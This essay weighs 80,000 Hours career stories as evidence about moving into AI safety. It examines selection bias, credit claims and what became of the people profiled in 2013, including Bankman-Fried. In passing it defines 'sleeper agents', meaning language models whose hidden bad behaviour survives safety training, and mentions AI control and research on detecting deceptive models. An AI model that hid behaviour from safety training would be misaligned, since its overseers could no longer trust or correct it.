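# 80,000 Hours career stories as evidence about moving into AI safety

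## What the career stories are and how they are made

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life (40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week). It publishes guides, a podcast and a job board, and offers advising, which consists of free one-to-one calls with applicants it selects. It also publishes career stories, short profiles of people who changed their plans after using its advice. Some of these people now work in AI safety (preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, here mainly through technical research) or AI policy (the laws, standards and institutions that govern AI). People considering the same move may well read a few of the stories before deciding, and how much they can learn from them depends a good deal on how 80,000 Hours chose and wrote them.

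Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, when both were at Oxford and unsure what to do with their own careers. By the organisation's own account, the two gave a lecture that February, and several people in the audience decided to change career entirely. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its early message strongly emphasised earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry, it has played that path down since around 2015 in favour of research, advocacy and policy work. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In early 2025 it put most of its effort into AI, because it thought most of the best career options it could see now involved the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

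80,000 Hours measures its success in plan changes, its term for changes in someone's career intentions that it helped to cause. Over 3,000 people have told the organisation that they made a significant plan change and expect to do more good as a result. A career story is a long account of one of these changes. It is written by 80,000 Hours, which counts the change as a success and is funded by donations, mainly from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The stories have therefore served a purpose besides informing readers, though that is no reason to disbelieve them.

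### The forms the stories have taken

In February 2014, 80,000 Hours (2014) posted fifteen stories that its staff had prepared the previous October. Each entry describes the person's background and earlier situation, how 80,000 Hours "intervened", how the person's plans changed, and what they were doing at the time of writing. Some add a statement in the person's own words. Robbie Shade's entry is typical of the shorter ones. Shade was a robotics doctoral student at Oxford, undecided between academia and industry, when he went to a talk on earning to give and was convinced at once. He helped build the 80,000 Hours website, took a job as a software engineer at Google and raised his giving pledge from 10% of his income to 25%.

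About half of the fifteen stories end in earning to give, and none ends in AI safety or AI policy. The closest is that of Jacob Nebel, a Princeton philosophy student who turned towards research on the risk of human extinction.

A second, longer collection came from an evaluation in December 2013. By then the staff had tracked more than 100 significant plan changes, and 80,000 Hours' *Studies of career change* presents 23 of the most impressive, plus four the staff collected later. Ten of the fifteen names from October reappear, so the two collections are not independent evidence. Unlike most of the earlier entries, several of the new ones record how much the person had donated, how much they expected to donate over the next three years, and what share of that they credited to 80,000 Hours.

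The current 80,000 Hours website mostly offers much shorter testimonials. *Personalised career advice*, the page where people apply for advising, has five, each one to three sentences long. Four are from people who now work on AI, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Institute for Law & AI, and Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. The fifth is from someone at the Good Food Institute.

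The quotation in these testimonials and the job title beneath it can belong to different years, so a hurried reader may credit the advice with a person's whole career. Rosie Campbell credits advising with a post at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but the title under her name is her later one at Eleos AI. Zac Kenton says introductions made through 80,000 Hours helped him get an internship at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but the title under his name is staff research scientist at DeepMind. Both people are specific about what the advice did for them.

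The gap is wider on a page headed "What others have said", where 80,000 Hours prints four more testimonials below its press coverage and endorsements from well-known authors. Two of the four people had already appeared in the 2013 collections. Nebel's testimonial is a shortened version of the statement he gave in 2013 as a master's student, but the page now gives his title as professor of philosophy at Princeton. The shortened version omits the most informative part of the original, in which Nebel explains that MacAskill persuaded him to give up a lucrative hedge fund internship and do research for 80,000 Hours instead. It says only that the organisation changed how he saw his prospects and introduced him to amazing people. Patrick Brinich-Langlois, a software engineer, is the only one of the four who sounds less enthusiastic. He took up programming on an adviser's recommendation and writes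 that he has not "yet achieved" his dreams.

The site has also had a section called "User stories" since July 2022. 80,000 Hours indexes the section under topics including career planning, effective altruism, personal fit and risk, but not under AI. According to the index, the section's main page was last changed in November 2025. The individual profiles are not dated there.

One of the people profiled there is Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* is a third-person narrative of a few hundred words, without the headings used in 2013. It begins with him finding the website as an undergraduate and ends with his present research. The profile has no byline or date, but it mentions his work on "sleeper agents" (language models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training), which came out in January 2024. It describes him as leading Anthropic's adversarial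 robustness team, while the advising page describes him as leading the AI control team. The two texts evidently date from different times, which a reader of only one couldn't know.

None of the fifteen stories from October 2013 describes a move into AI, while four of the five testimonials on the advising page do. Part of this increase must be real, since AI safety offered very few jobs in 2013. But 80,000 Hours has also changed what it recommends and whom it advises. It now looks for applicants who want to work on its pressing problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". Selecting applicants this way would by itself lead to mostly AI testimonials, whether moving into AI had become easier or harder.

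### How staff wrote the 2013 stories, and why

For the October collection, 80,000 Hours staff wrote each story and emailed it to its subject. They encouraged subjects to point out inaccuracies and any "exaggerations of our influence", and each subject approved the exact wording. Four of the fifteen stories are anonymous, but 80,000 Hours does not mark which, and every entry carries an ordinary-looking name. Staff had prepared four more stories but lacked permission to publish them. They followed much the same process for the second collection, drawing on survey answers, advising notes (advising was then called coaching), their own knowledge and the October texts, and again confirming the final wording with the subjects. Four of those entries are also anonymous.

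This is a decent procedure, and better than most testimonials get. A charity applying for a grant does not usually ask people whether it has overstated its influence on them. Perez's profile has no comparable note explaining who wrote it, how staff chose him, or whether he approved the text.

80,000 Hours called the October stories "a good proof of concept", saying they showed that talking to people about its ideas, within a community, could lead to significant changes of career plan. It also used them to estimate a lower bound on its impact. Those who had switched to earning to give had already donated about $150,000 to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or to effective altruist organisations. Staff were confident that the group would give more than $1 million over the following three years, "of which a large portion is due to us".

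Hand-picked cases can serve as a proof of concept. One true story is enough to show that a talk and some conversations can redirect a career, even if staff went looking for that story. The cases can also set a lower bound on donations, because if these people gave $150,000, all users together gave at least that much. It is harder to tell how much of that giving 80,000 Hours caused. Tim Jones, who donated $40,000 in his first three months at a trading firm, had already pledged 10% of his income before the organisation advised him, so some of his giving would have happened anyway. The $1 million is also a forecast, and parts of it are shaky. It was justified partly by Matt Gibb's start-up, whose founders had bound themselves to donate a third of the proceeds of any sale. In the second collection, 80,000 Hours put Gibb's donations over the next three years at "£100k in expectation, though likely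 to be zero", so that estimate depended on a small chance of a large sum.

A person considering a move into AI safety already knows that it can be done. They want to know how often it works for people like them and what difference the advice makes, which are different questions from the grant-maker's.

### What to ask of a career story

80,000 Hours acknowledged selection bias in its October collection, meaning that the people included differ systematically from those left out. Staff aimed for "the more impressive examples that we were most familiar with", which favoured people they knew personally and cases from the organisation's first two years. Of the fifteen people, nine had studied at Oxford, and all but one were students when the organisation reached them. At least eight had interned or volunteered for 80,000 Hours or its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and two of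 those, Richard Batty and Matt Gibb, had been involved in founding 80,000 Hours. The collection therefore offers little evidence about how somebody in their thirties with a mortgage and no friends in the movement would fare.

The newer stories have passed through more filters, most of them before the writing starts. By early 2026 the website had drawn over 10 million readers, and 80,000 Hours had advised about 7,500 people. It chooses whom to advise partly by looking for "the ability to excel in a challenging career", and it screens applicants partly with an automated system built on more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. After that, someone has to change their plans, report the change, do well enough to make a good story, and agree to appear. The About page features a few readers "whose stories we're especially proud of", which in effect excludes anyone who spent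 a year applying for AI safety jobs and then went back to their old job.

A reader therefore cannot estimate the odds of success from success stories alone, however many there are. A page of five such stories would look the same whether ten or ninety out of every hundred people who tried the move had succeeded.

Another question is what the person would have done without the advice. Nearly every entry in the 2013 format helps to answer this by recording the person's earlier plans or situation, and the best entries also estimate how much difference the advice made. Peter Hurford, who gave up the idea of a doctorate in political science for software engineering, expected to donate around $60,000 over three years. He reckoned this was at least $45,000 more than he would have given as a doctoral student, and he credited 80,000 Hours with half of the difference, so the organisation could claim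 roughly $22,500 of the $60,000. In the same 80,000 Hours collection, Adam Gleave, then a computer science student at Cambridge, attributed 70% of his future donations to the organisation, while Andrew Farmer, a mathematics student at MIT, attributed about 15% of his total impact to it.

These percentages are guesses, and no one can make them well. An earlier plan is also a weak guide to what would have happened, particularly for a student. Sam Bankman-Fried's entry lists politics, journalism and academia as the careers he was considering, and a twenty-year-old considering such different careers will probably change his mind several times whoever he talks to. Sam Hilton, who became a policy analyst at the UK Treasury, said in his statement for 80,000 Hours, "It is hard to tell exactly what effect 80,000 hours has had".

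In 2013, the staff and the subject checked each account, and no outsider took part. The subject is the right person to catch a wrong date or job title, and may be the only person who can say what a conversation felt like. But many of these subjects were friends, interns or volunteers of the organisation, and because they had to approve the wording, they could remove anything embarrassing. Sceptical readers can check much of a recent profile such as Perez's themselves, because doctorates, papers and jobs leave public records. They can't check whether a call with an adviser tipped a decision, which is the claim that would justify the advice. Only the two people on the call could know that, and even they might be wrong.

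Careful checking also covers a story only up to the time it is checked. Every statement in Bankman-Fried's original entry may have been accurate when he approved it, but in November 2022, after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours added a note saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

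## The routes into AI safety and AI policy that the profiles record

Ethan Perez's story is 80,000 Hours' fullest recent account of a move into AI safety. Rosie Campbell, Zac Kenton and Cullen O'Keefe get only a few sentences each on its website, though other organisations have published short accounts of Campbell's career. All four now work on AI, and they took quite different routes into the field.

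### Ethan Perez

According to 80,000 Hours, Perez was an undergraduate in computer science when he came across its page on the world's most pressing problems. He started thinking about the dangers of advanced AI and read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence. He found the argument that AI could have extremely large long-term effects compelling. He was also re-examining his religious faith and trying to work out what he valued, so he was probably more open than most people to changing direction.

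He then had an advising call about whether the long-term effects of AI should influence his career. He was particularly inspired by debate, a proposed safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins. He took an internship at Mila, the research institute in Quebec. A while later he considered leaving it, and postponing a PhD, to start a robotics company with a friend from his lab. After a last-minute second call with an adviser, he decided that he should probably get more research experience and the PhD. He earned the doctorate at New York University, with a thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models. In 2022 he joined the AI company Anthropic as a research scientist.

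80,000 Hours gives a date only for the last of these steps. American doctorates in computer science commonly take four to six years, so the calls and the internship probably happened in 2018 or earlier. The move from finding the website to the job at Anthropic probably took five years or more.

The story also leaves out much of what an applicant would want to know: how Perez got an internship at Mila as an undergraduate, whether any doctoral programmes turned him down, who supervised his PhD, who paid for it, and what his grades were. In his testimonial on 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the page where people apply for advising, he rates the advice above most of what he got from "the peers or mentors I would typically go to". He evidently had mentors, but none of them appears in the story. A reader could conclude that a website, a book and two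 calls were enough to make him a safety researcher, though his years in research labs must have contributed more.

It is hard to tell what the first call changed, because Perez had already read Bostrom and decided that AI safety deserved a closer look. The second call is better evidence, because he had a definite alternative and had to choose. But 80,000 Hours does not record which way he was leaning beforehand, and he had planned only to postpone the PhD. Without the call, he might have reached the same job a few years later, or he might have stayed in robotics.

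### Campbell, Kenton and O'Keefe

Campbell was a research engineer at the BBC, where one of her projects used machine learning to automate coverage of live events. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, a short interview for a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, she says that she saw both the promise and the dangers of AI as she learned about it. Around the same time she discovered effective altruism and its arguments for working on AI safety. She had studied physics, philosophy and computer science, and thought she might suit the field. In a session with her, 80,000 Hours then suggested a job at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she became assistant director.

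Rosie Campbell's new job took her from technical work into operations and management. "I took a risk and luckily it worked out," she says, though career testimonials seldom mention luck. On the Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, a page from her time at OpenAI, she says she left research engineering in 2017. The Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell* lists her jobs after Berkeley: head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, policy researcher at OpenAI, and managing director of Eleos AI. The advice therefore led directly to the first of her four jobs in the field. None of these accounts mentions a further degree or a trial period before the move.

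Kenton credits 80,000 Hours with introducing him to experts in AI safety and to other people hoping to follow a similar path. He says these introductions played a big part in his getting an internship at Mila. The organisation also helped him win an effective altruism grant for research related to AI safety. He appears on the page as "Dr", but without the subject or date of his doctorate, so readers hoping to copy him can't tell whether he arrived at Mila as a trained researcher from another discipline or as something closer to a beginner.

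O'Keefe's testimonial is the vaguest. He says advising showed him that he could have a career that was both ethically and personally rewarding, and that his options were broader than he had thought, "even with my heavy involvement in effective altruism". He is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, but he mentions no introduction, job or decision that resulted from the advice. His case suggests that a call can help someone who already knows the community well, but a solicitor wondering how to get into AI policy would learn little from it.

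A much quicker move appears on 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page that accompanies one of its videos. An adviser introduced an unnamed advisee to the chief of staff at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. The chief of staff encouraged the advisee to apply for a newly published role that the advisee had missed on the job boards, and the advisee had the job within a few weeks of the introduction. But the adviser had also been immersing the advisee in AI safety, and the testimonial does not record how long that took.

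### A nurse's move into biosecurity

80,000 Hours also profiled a nurse in *Rashida Polk*, which describes the downsides of changing careers more openly. Polk had worked for years in cardiovascular and intensive care units, including during the COVID-19 pandemic, and took a nursing post in Sudan in 2021. She found 80,000 Hours through a productivity YouTuber it had sponsored. Its career guide helped her connect her interest in pandemics, which went back to 2009, with the idea of working in biosecurity. An adviser discussed how her experience might fit a policy job and introduced her to people in the field. She eventually applied for a fellowship with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, through which she now works on biological risks for a US Senate committee.

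Polk says that she had few role models for leaving nursing, that many of her skills did not transfer, and that she worried about money and giving up her seniority. Perez's story includes nothing comparable, perhaps partly because students have less to give up. People in mid-career will probably learn more from Polk than from Perez, even if they want to work on AI.

| Person | Starting point | First step into the field | Length of the move | What the advice supplied |
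|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | Computer science undergraduate | Internship at Mila | Probably five years or more, including a PhD | Discussion of AI risk; help with one decision |
| Campbell | BBC research engineer | Job at a Berkeley research centre | One change of job, around 2017 | A job lead |
| Kenton | Has a doctorate, subject not given | Internship at Mila | Not given | Introductions; help winning a grant |
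| O'Keefe | Already active in effective altruism | Not given | Not given | A wider view of the options |
| Polk | Intensive care nurse | Policy fellowship | Not given, but after 2021 | A written guide, a call and introductions |

The last column is the most useful one for somebody deciding whether to apply for advising. In these cases, 80,000 Hours supplied information, contacts and a conversation, which take little effort to give and can help a lot at the right moment. It didn't train any of these people, who got their skills elsewhere.

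### Testing the lessons

Perez's story most clearly suggests building research experience first, and Kenton's internship roughly fits that lesson. Campbell did nearly the opposite, giving up technical work to enter the field and then rising through management and policy jobs. Polk's story mentions no research experience. So the lesson applies to people who want to be researchers, and it doesn't give a good programme manager a reason to spend five years on a doctorate.

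Even for researchers, the qualifications needed depend on the job. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer without a background in machine learning could apply right now to contribute to empirical research. Someone who could get into one of the ten best machine learning PhD programmes would be on track to lead research. Perez took this second path and now leads a team. A contributor to *How to be an AI safety research engineer* argues that bachelor's and master's degrees tend to be a better use of time than a PhD, which is sometimes worth starting but not finishing. This person got a job at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, after teaching its material at university. The teaching is a good example of an easily obtained credential, but it is weak evidence about research jobs.

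There are more cases of introductions. Kenton, Polk and the SaferAI advisee all describe one, and Campbell's job lead helped in much the same way. It is less clear how much an introduction adds. The SaferAI role was already public, so the advisee might have found it through an email alert, though an alert would not have come with encouragement from the chief of staff. Anyone whom 80,000 Hours declines to advise would also have to find their own contacts, and the stories contain very little about how to do that.

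Taking a small step before making a large commitment also looks sensible. Perez tried research as an intern before he committed to a doctorate, and Kenton also did an internship. Polk talked to people in biosecurity before applying for a fellowship. Campbell is the exception again. Her move presumably meant leaving Britain for California as well as changing her kind of work, and she describes it as a risk. The lesson still holds despite her case, mostly because a trial is most valuable to people who discover that they dislike the work or are bad at it, and the profiles don't cover those people.

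Perez's second call suggests that it helps to get outside advice while a decision is still open. On its advising page, 80,000 Hours invites applicants to mention urgent decisions and says it is most keen to speak again with people whose situation has changed. But it doesn't guarantee repeat calls and usually takes about two weeks to answer an application, so applicants can't count on a last-minute call like his. A sensible friend who knows the field could probably ask many of the same questions.

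### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours now publishes advice saying that people can move much faster than Perez did. Matt Beard spoke to hundreds of people about careers in AI risk as one of its advisers. In *How to get into AI safety in three months*, he argues that many people can make the move in that time if they are "efficient and driven". He advises them to learn the basics, work out what they are comparatively good at, test it with small projects, get feedback, meet people and apply. He estimates that the basic reading takes a couple of dozen hours and suggests half an hour a day. At that pace, the reading takes about seven weeks, which is over half of the three months. He also says that people without relevant experience may first need to spend a year gaining it in another job, such as software engineering or congressional staffing.

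His evidence is that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. To judge whether the steps help, a reader would also need to know how many people followed them and didn't find work. Some searches also take longer than three months. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, one job-seeker's account, describes a search that was under way by November 2024 and continued through April 2025, with 50 rejections.

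In May 2026, Benjamin Todd similarly told the podcast host Qureshi (2026) that people without a background in AI could get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. He urged haste partly because Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish between about 2031 and 2033. If Clark is right, the research they trained for will probably have changed a great deal by then. Todd also describes a scenario in which AI progress stalls for decades, and he doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. But taking Perez's route today means betting that progress will be slower, or that research leaders will stay useful after AI does much of the research.

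80,000 Hours was promoting fast technical routes into the field before the current urgency, in an early podcast episode with two machine learning engineers, *PhD or programming?* Its attention to people outside technical work has changed more. In April 2026 it published *AI safety needs more than engineers*, and Todd told Qureshi that many of the organisations it surveys name operations as their biggest shortage. They want people who can manage staff, keep accounts, find offices and hire. Campbell's move therefore looks like a better model for many readers than Perez's.

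*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* also describes a shortage of generalists, but argues that ambitious junior people have no good path into generalist jobs. Drawing on two years of running training programmes, it says they take technical or policy fellowships instead and become researchers even when the work doesn't suit them. The post also advertises a residency for generalists, which gives its writers a reason to stress the gap. Still, its argument is compatible with what Todd says if he is thinking mainly of people who have already managed teams or budgets elsewhere, since junior people without that experience can't use that route yet.

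Todd advises applicants to build a public portfolio with a project they can show employers, which seems right for a researcher or writer. But in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), a recent entrant questions whether writing in public is a good use of time for someone who specialises in operations. The same person has heard "whispers of exploitation" from people who felt they had to work for free to get paid work. Some employers do pay for work tests, and the job-seeker in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* earned $1,510 for 27 hours of them. For someone short of money, paid tests are probably a better choice than months of unpaid projects.

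The older stories also come from a much smaller field. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on AI risk in 2022, the year Perez joined Anthropic, and there were presumably fewer when Campbell left the BBC. One well-connected adviser could then know a large share of the people who were hiring. Advisers can still make useful introductions, as the SaferAI case shows, but a single call can now connect applicants with a smaller share of the field, so they have more reason to also use job boards, courses and fellowships.

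Funding has changed too. Kenton's grant supported one person's research, whereas Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving now offers preseed grants of $200,000 to $2 million to people who will start AI safety organisations. According to 80,000 Hours, the hard part is finding founders. These grants are much more useful to an experienced manager with a plan than to a newcomer who wants six months' living costs to find out whether research suits them, which is closer to what Kenton's grant might have paid for.

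Some of the newer advice does not require a career change. On a page for viewers of its video, 80,000 Hours tells lawyers, teachers and people in finance that they could have a lot of influence where they are if they learn enough about AI. Todd likewise suggests that people can donate, correct misconceptions and build political support without changing careers. A lawyer who learns about AI and stays at the same firm may be following 80,000 Hours' advice, but would not suit a story about changing careers.

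## What became of the people profiled in 2013

The people in the 2013 collections have had about thirteen years to carry out their plans or drop them. Their stories are useful because 80,000 Hours recorded each person's plans before anyone knew the outcome.

The 15 stories from October and the 27 in the later collection contain 32 distinct names. One story appears in both under different names, so there are at most 31 people. Some of the names are pseudonyms.

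### What they planned to do

None of the 27 people in the longer collection planned to work on AI. By a rough count, 13 planned to earn to give, seven worked for or had founded an effective altruism organisation, and three were going into research. Of the other four, one was heading for politics, one for the civil service and one for medicine, and one had not yet decided.

AI hardly came up in the wider group either. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* evaluated the 107 plan changes the organisation then knew of and described a random sample of about twenty. Only one person in the sample had decided that AI was the most important cause. He remained a programmer and intended to donate to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation.

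The bar for a plan change was fairly low. People had to shift their confidence in a mission, cause or next step by at least 20 percentage points and attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and staff had to find the explanation plausible. In the organisation's own example, someone who would probably have gone to medical school anyway moves from a 55% to a 75% chance of choosing it over law school.

80,000 Hours dated 14 of the 107 changes to 2011, 34 to 2012 and 59 to 2013. It reported a total of 188 by April 2015 (*We've caused 188 significant plan changes*, 2015) and 1,854 by November 2016 (*End of year update on plan changes*). These figures aren't directly comparable, because by 2016 the definition no longer mentioned 20%, and people qualified if they told the organisation that it had changed their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The website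 also had about nine times as many visitors in the first eleven months of 2016 as in all of 2013.

All of these tallies count intentions. The early evidence on what people did came from a survey in January and February 2014, in which 80,000 Hours asked respondents whether they had followed through. Of 63 people with a significant plan change, 28 had taken significant steps and eight had taken small ones. Two had run into difficulties, and the rest left the question blank or said it was too soon. 80,000 Hours found little sign of people abandoning their plans, but many had made those plans only in the previous year. In the next annual survey, 13 people already on the list again reported a significant change, and 80,000 Hours thought five of them had made a second one.

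### Three people who moved towards AI

Public pages show what at least five of the 31 people did into the 2020s: Adam Gleave, Jess Whittlestone, Niel Bowerman, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jacob Nebel, the philosopher who became a professor at Princeton. A fuller search would probably find more. Gleave, Whittlestone and Bowerman went on to work on AI, but three out of five doesn't show what share of the whole group did, because people with public careers are the easiest to find.

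In 2013 Gleave was studying computer science at Cambridge. He had become more inclined towards finance, had accepted an internship in quantitative trading, and expected to donate £50,000 over three years. At first he largely followed this plan. His published CV lists summer internships at the trading firm Jane Street in 2014 and 2015, then a master's degree, then a job at the hedge fund GSA Capital from October 2016. It also lists a June 2015 *Telegraph* article, "The new high fliers giving it all away". But he left GSA Capital in August 2017 and began a doctorate in AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of AI safety. In 2022 he co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. According to FAR.AI's page *Adam Gleave*, his recent work includes detecting hidden or deceptive behaviour in advanced models.

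The CV doesn't record his donations, so it is unclear from it whether he reached £50,000. He had a full-time salary for only the last few months of the three years, which would have made that difficult. Anyone who read his profile in 2018 and thought he was still a trader giving his money away would have been a year out of date.

Whittlestone had planned a doctorate in philosophy. After several conversations with 80,000 Hours staff and an internship there, she chose one in the psychology of decision-making, hoping to promote better practices within academia. She told the organisation the degree would give her skills and contacts to "keep many options open later on".

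It did, though AI was not among the options she mentioned. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), an interview for a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, she says she spent a year of the doctorate working part-time for the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. On some projects she advised government departments on machine learning, and it struck her how keen officials were to use tools they didn't really understand. Early in 2018 she applied for a research post in AI policy at Cambridge and got it. She later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to its page *Dr Jess Whittlestone*.

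Whittlestone doesn't mention 80,000 Hours in the interview, but this is only weak evidence against its influence. An academic interviewed for her employer's website has little reason to bring up a careers charity she worked with nine years earlier. In 2013 she said it "revolutionised" how she thought about her career. Both accounts could be true if the advice led her to the doctorate, and the doctorate led her by chance to a job where she encountered AI. She was also never an ordinary user of the service, since she played a key role in developing its coaching and research, according to Effective Altruism's speaker biography, *Jess Whittlestone*.

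Bowerman was even closer to the organisation, having helped to set it up. A climate physicist at Oxford, he had planned to advise governments or NGOs. He spent several months considering earning to give, then went to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He later became assistant director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from AI and biotechnology, and helped raise £3 million there. He joined 80,000 Hours in 2017 and worked on AI policy. *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, 2024) confirmed his appointment.

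80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman* is still among the profiles on its website. It now opens with a 2025 update that covers his becoming chief executive and warns readers that the rest is old. Further down, under the heading "What is Niel doing now?", it still lists him as assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a job he had left by 2017.

Peter Hurford, the political science student who had turned to software engineering, may be a fourth case. *Peter Wildeford*, a page from the AI safety training programme MATS, describes the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who previously worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer. The first name and engineering experience match Hurford's, but the page doesn't mention a former surname.

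Gleave, Whittlestone and Bowerman all changed direction again after 2013, but all three stayed close to effective altruism. Gleave spent about two hours a week in 2018 and 2019 as a career mentor for 80,000 Hours, advising people who wanted to go into AI research. Commitment to the movement may generally outlast a particular plan. *More empirical data on value drift* roughly estimates that, of the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011, three had dropped out of effective altruism after nine years and two were less involved, leaving 12 as engaged as before. These were founders and early volunteers, so ordinary readers of a careers website probably drift away faster.

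### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried's 2013 entry looked much like Gleave's. He was a physics student at MIT with no settled plan. He had become more favourable to earning to give through lectures, the people he met and conversations with 80,000 Hours staff, and members of the community had told him about an internship at a trading firm. He intended to donate everything he didn't need to live on.

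He had not yet donated anything. In the second collection, 80,000 Hours recorded that he expected to give about £100,000 over three years, then about $1 million a year if he stayed in finance, and that he credited this mainly to the organisation. 80,000 Hours also gave his job offer as one reason for its $1 million forecast.

Bankman-Fried then founded FTX and became far richer than anyone had forecast. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as a positive example of earning to give and interviewed him on its podcast. It also recommended his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, as a place to work or apply for funding. By then his story was being used to promote earning to give to a much larger audience than the list of fifteen students had reached.

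FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* that Bankman-Fried's fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier that year, had "all but evaporated". 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had celebrated his apparent success and encouraged him to earn to give. It began removing passages that presented him as a model, and on 17 November it added the notice to his 2013 story. It removed its links to the Future Fund at the end of the month. Prosecutors charged him in December, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

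In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed the changes it had made to its advice. Its article on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and discussed the risks of harm and corruption more. Staff told readers to limit the downsides of a plan before seeking its upsides, and to avoid doing anything that seems very wrong by ordinary standards, even if it appears to serve a greater good. They toned down the language of maximising because they thought Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise naively might have contributed to what happened at FTX. They also put slightly less emphasis on getting involved in effective altruism.

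According to one line in that list, staff had started "doing more vetting" of the case studies on the site, but the post gives no details. Better vetting might have stopped 80,000 Hours from promoting Bankman-Fried when he was a billionaire whose business it didn't understand, but it could hardly have helped in 2013, when he was a student with an internship. For old stories, a dated update like Bowerman's would help more, as would regularly checking whether the person is still a suitable example. *Our mistakes* calls featuring Bankman-Fried so prominently a mistake that 80,000 Hours deeply regrets, and explains that the organisation kept the 2013 story online, with notes, for the public record.

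In the 2014 evaluation, staff also didn't list the possibility that one of the 107 people would do enormous harm. They asked whether one or two of the group might have an "extreme impact", and suggested that someone might found a highly influential organisation, donate tens of millions of pounds or win elected office. They also considered why the plan changes might be worth less than they cost. The research might be misleading, few people might stick to their plans, or other groups might have had the same influence anyway.

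### Half of what?

Hurford's entry shows how a claim of credit works, because it includes all the numbers. The $22,500 credit for his planned $60,000 of donations depends on one reading of the sentence "He attributes 50% of this to 80,000 Hours."

On that reading, "this" means the extra $45,000 that he expected to give by not doing a PhD. If it means everything he planned to give, the claim is $30,000. The first reading makes more sense, because on these figures he would have given up to $15,000 as a doctoral student anyway. He was already a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. On the second reading, 80,000 Hours also claims credit for half of that $15,000, which accounts for the $7,500 gap.

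Both answers assume that he would otherwise have done the PhD. He was already involved in effective altruism, so friends there might have talked him into a well-paid job without help from 80,000 Hours. If there was a one-in-three chance of that, and he would then have given the same $60,000, the expected gain from his change of plan falls from $45,000 to $30,000, and half of that is $15,000. He may have already allowed for this when he chose 50%, but the entry doesn't explain what he meant by the figure.

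Percentages are also a poor way to divide credit between influences that work together, because someone might reasonably answer "50%" in two different situations. If Hurford needed both 80,000 Hours and his friends to change his mind, removing either would have eliminated the whole $45,000. If either would have been enough, removing 80,000 Hours alone would have changed nothing.

In the 2014 evaluation, 80,000 Hours recorded that he had donated $1,100, and staff later raised the figure on the public page to more than $16,800. This is some evidence that he followed through on the forecast giving, but it doesn't show what he would have given otherwise.

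80,000 Hours added such estimates together to judge its own value. The 39 people pursuing earning to give expected to donate more than £2.5 million over three years and attributed about £700,000 of it to the organisation. Five people accounted for £565,000 of that amount, so errors in a few guesses could change the total a lot. Staff acknowledged that people might be overconfident or might want to say what staff hoped to hear.

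The sums were much larger where a plan change led to an organisation. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician listed in 2013 as "Owen CB", had gone to work at the Global Priorities Project, a think tank that 80,000 Hours helped to start. The project had argued for moving British aid money into research, and the government later reallocated £2.5 billion. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported the project's estimate that this was worth as much as donating $2 billion to $30 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation. 80,000 Hours called the estimate highly uncertain and didn't know how far the project was responsible, but argued that even a small contribution could justify its own costs over a hundred times. That may be right, but it depends on the think tank having influenced the government, and nobody had measured that influence.

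A later check suggests that 80,000 Hours tended to overstate its impact. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at its funder Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in its 2018 review more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise. Some then described a much smaller role for the organisation. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the tracked plan changes by a factor of two, and 80,000 Hours accepted that it had been "overly credulous". The overstatement was greatest for people who already had ties to effective altruism, since the movement often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours. Most of the best-known people from 2013 had such ties. Halving Hurford's $22,500 would give $11,250, but this is only a rough estimate because the correction is based on a different group of people.

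### Did the advice lead them into AI?

In 2013, people credited 80,000 Hours for things other than a move into AI. Gleave's 70% referred to his future donations, and Whittlestone was describing how she chose a doctorate. Neither could have had in mind an AI career that began four or five years later.

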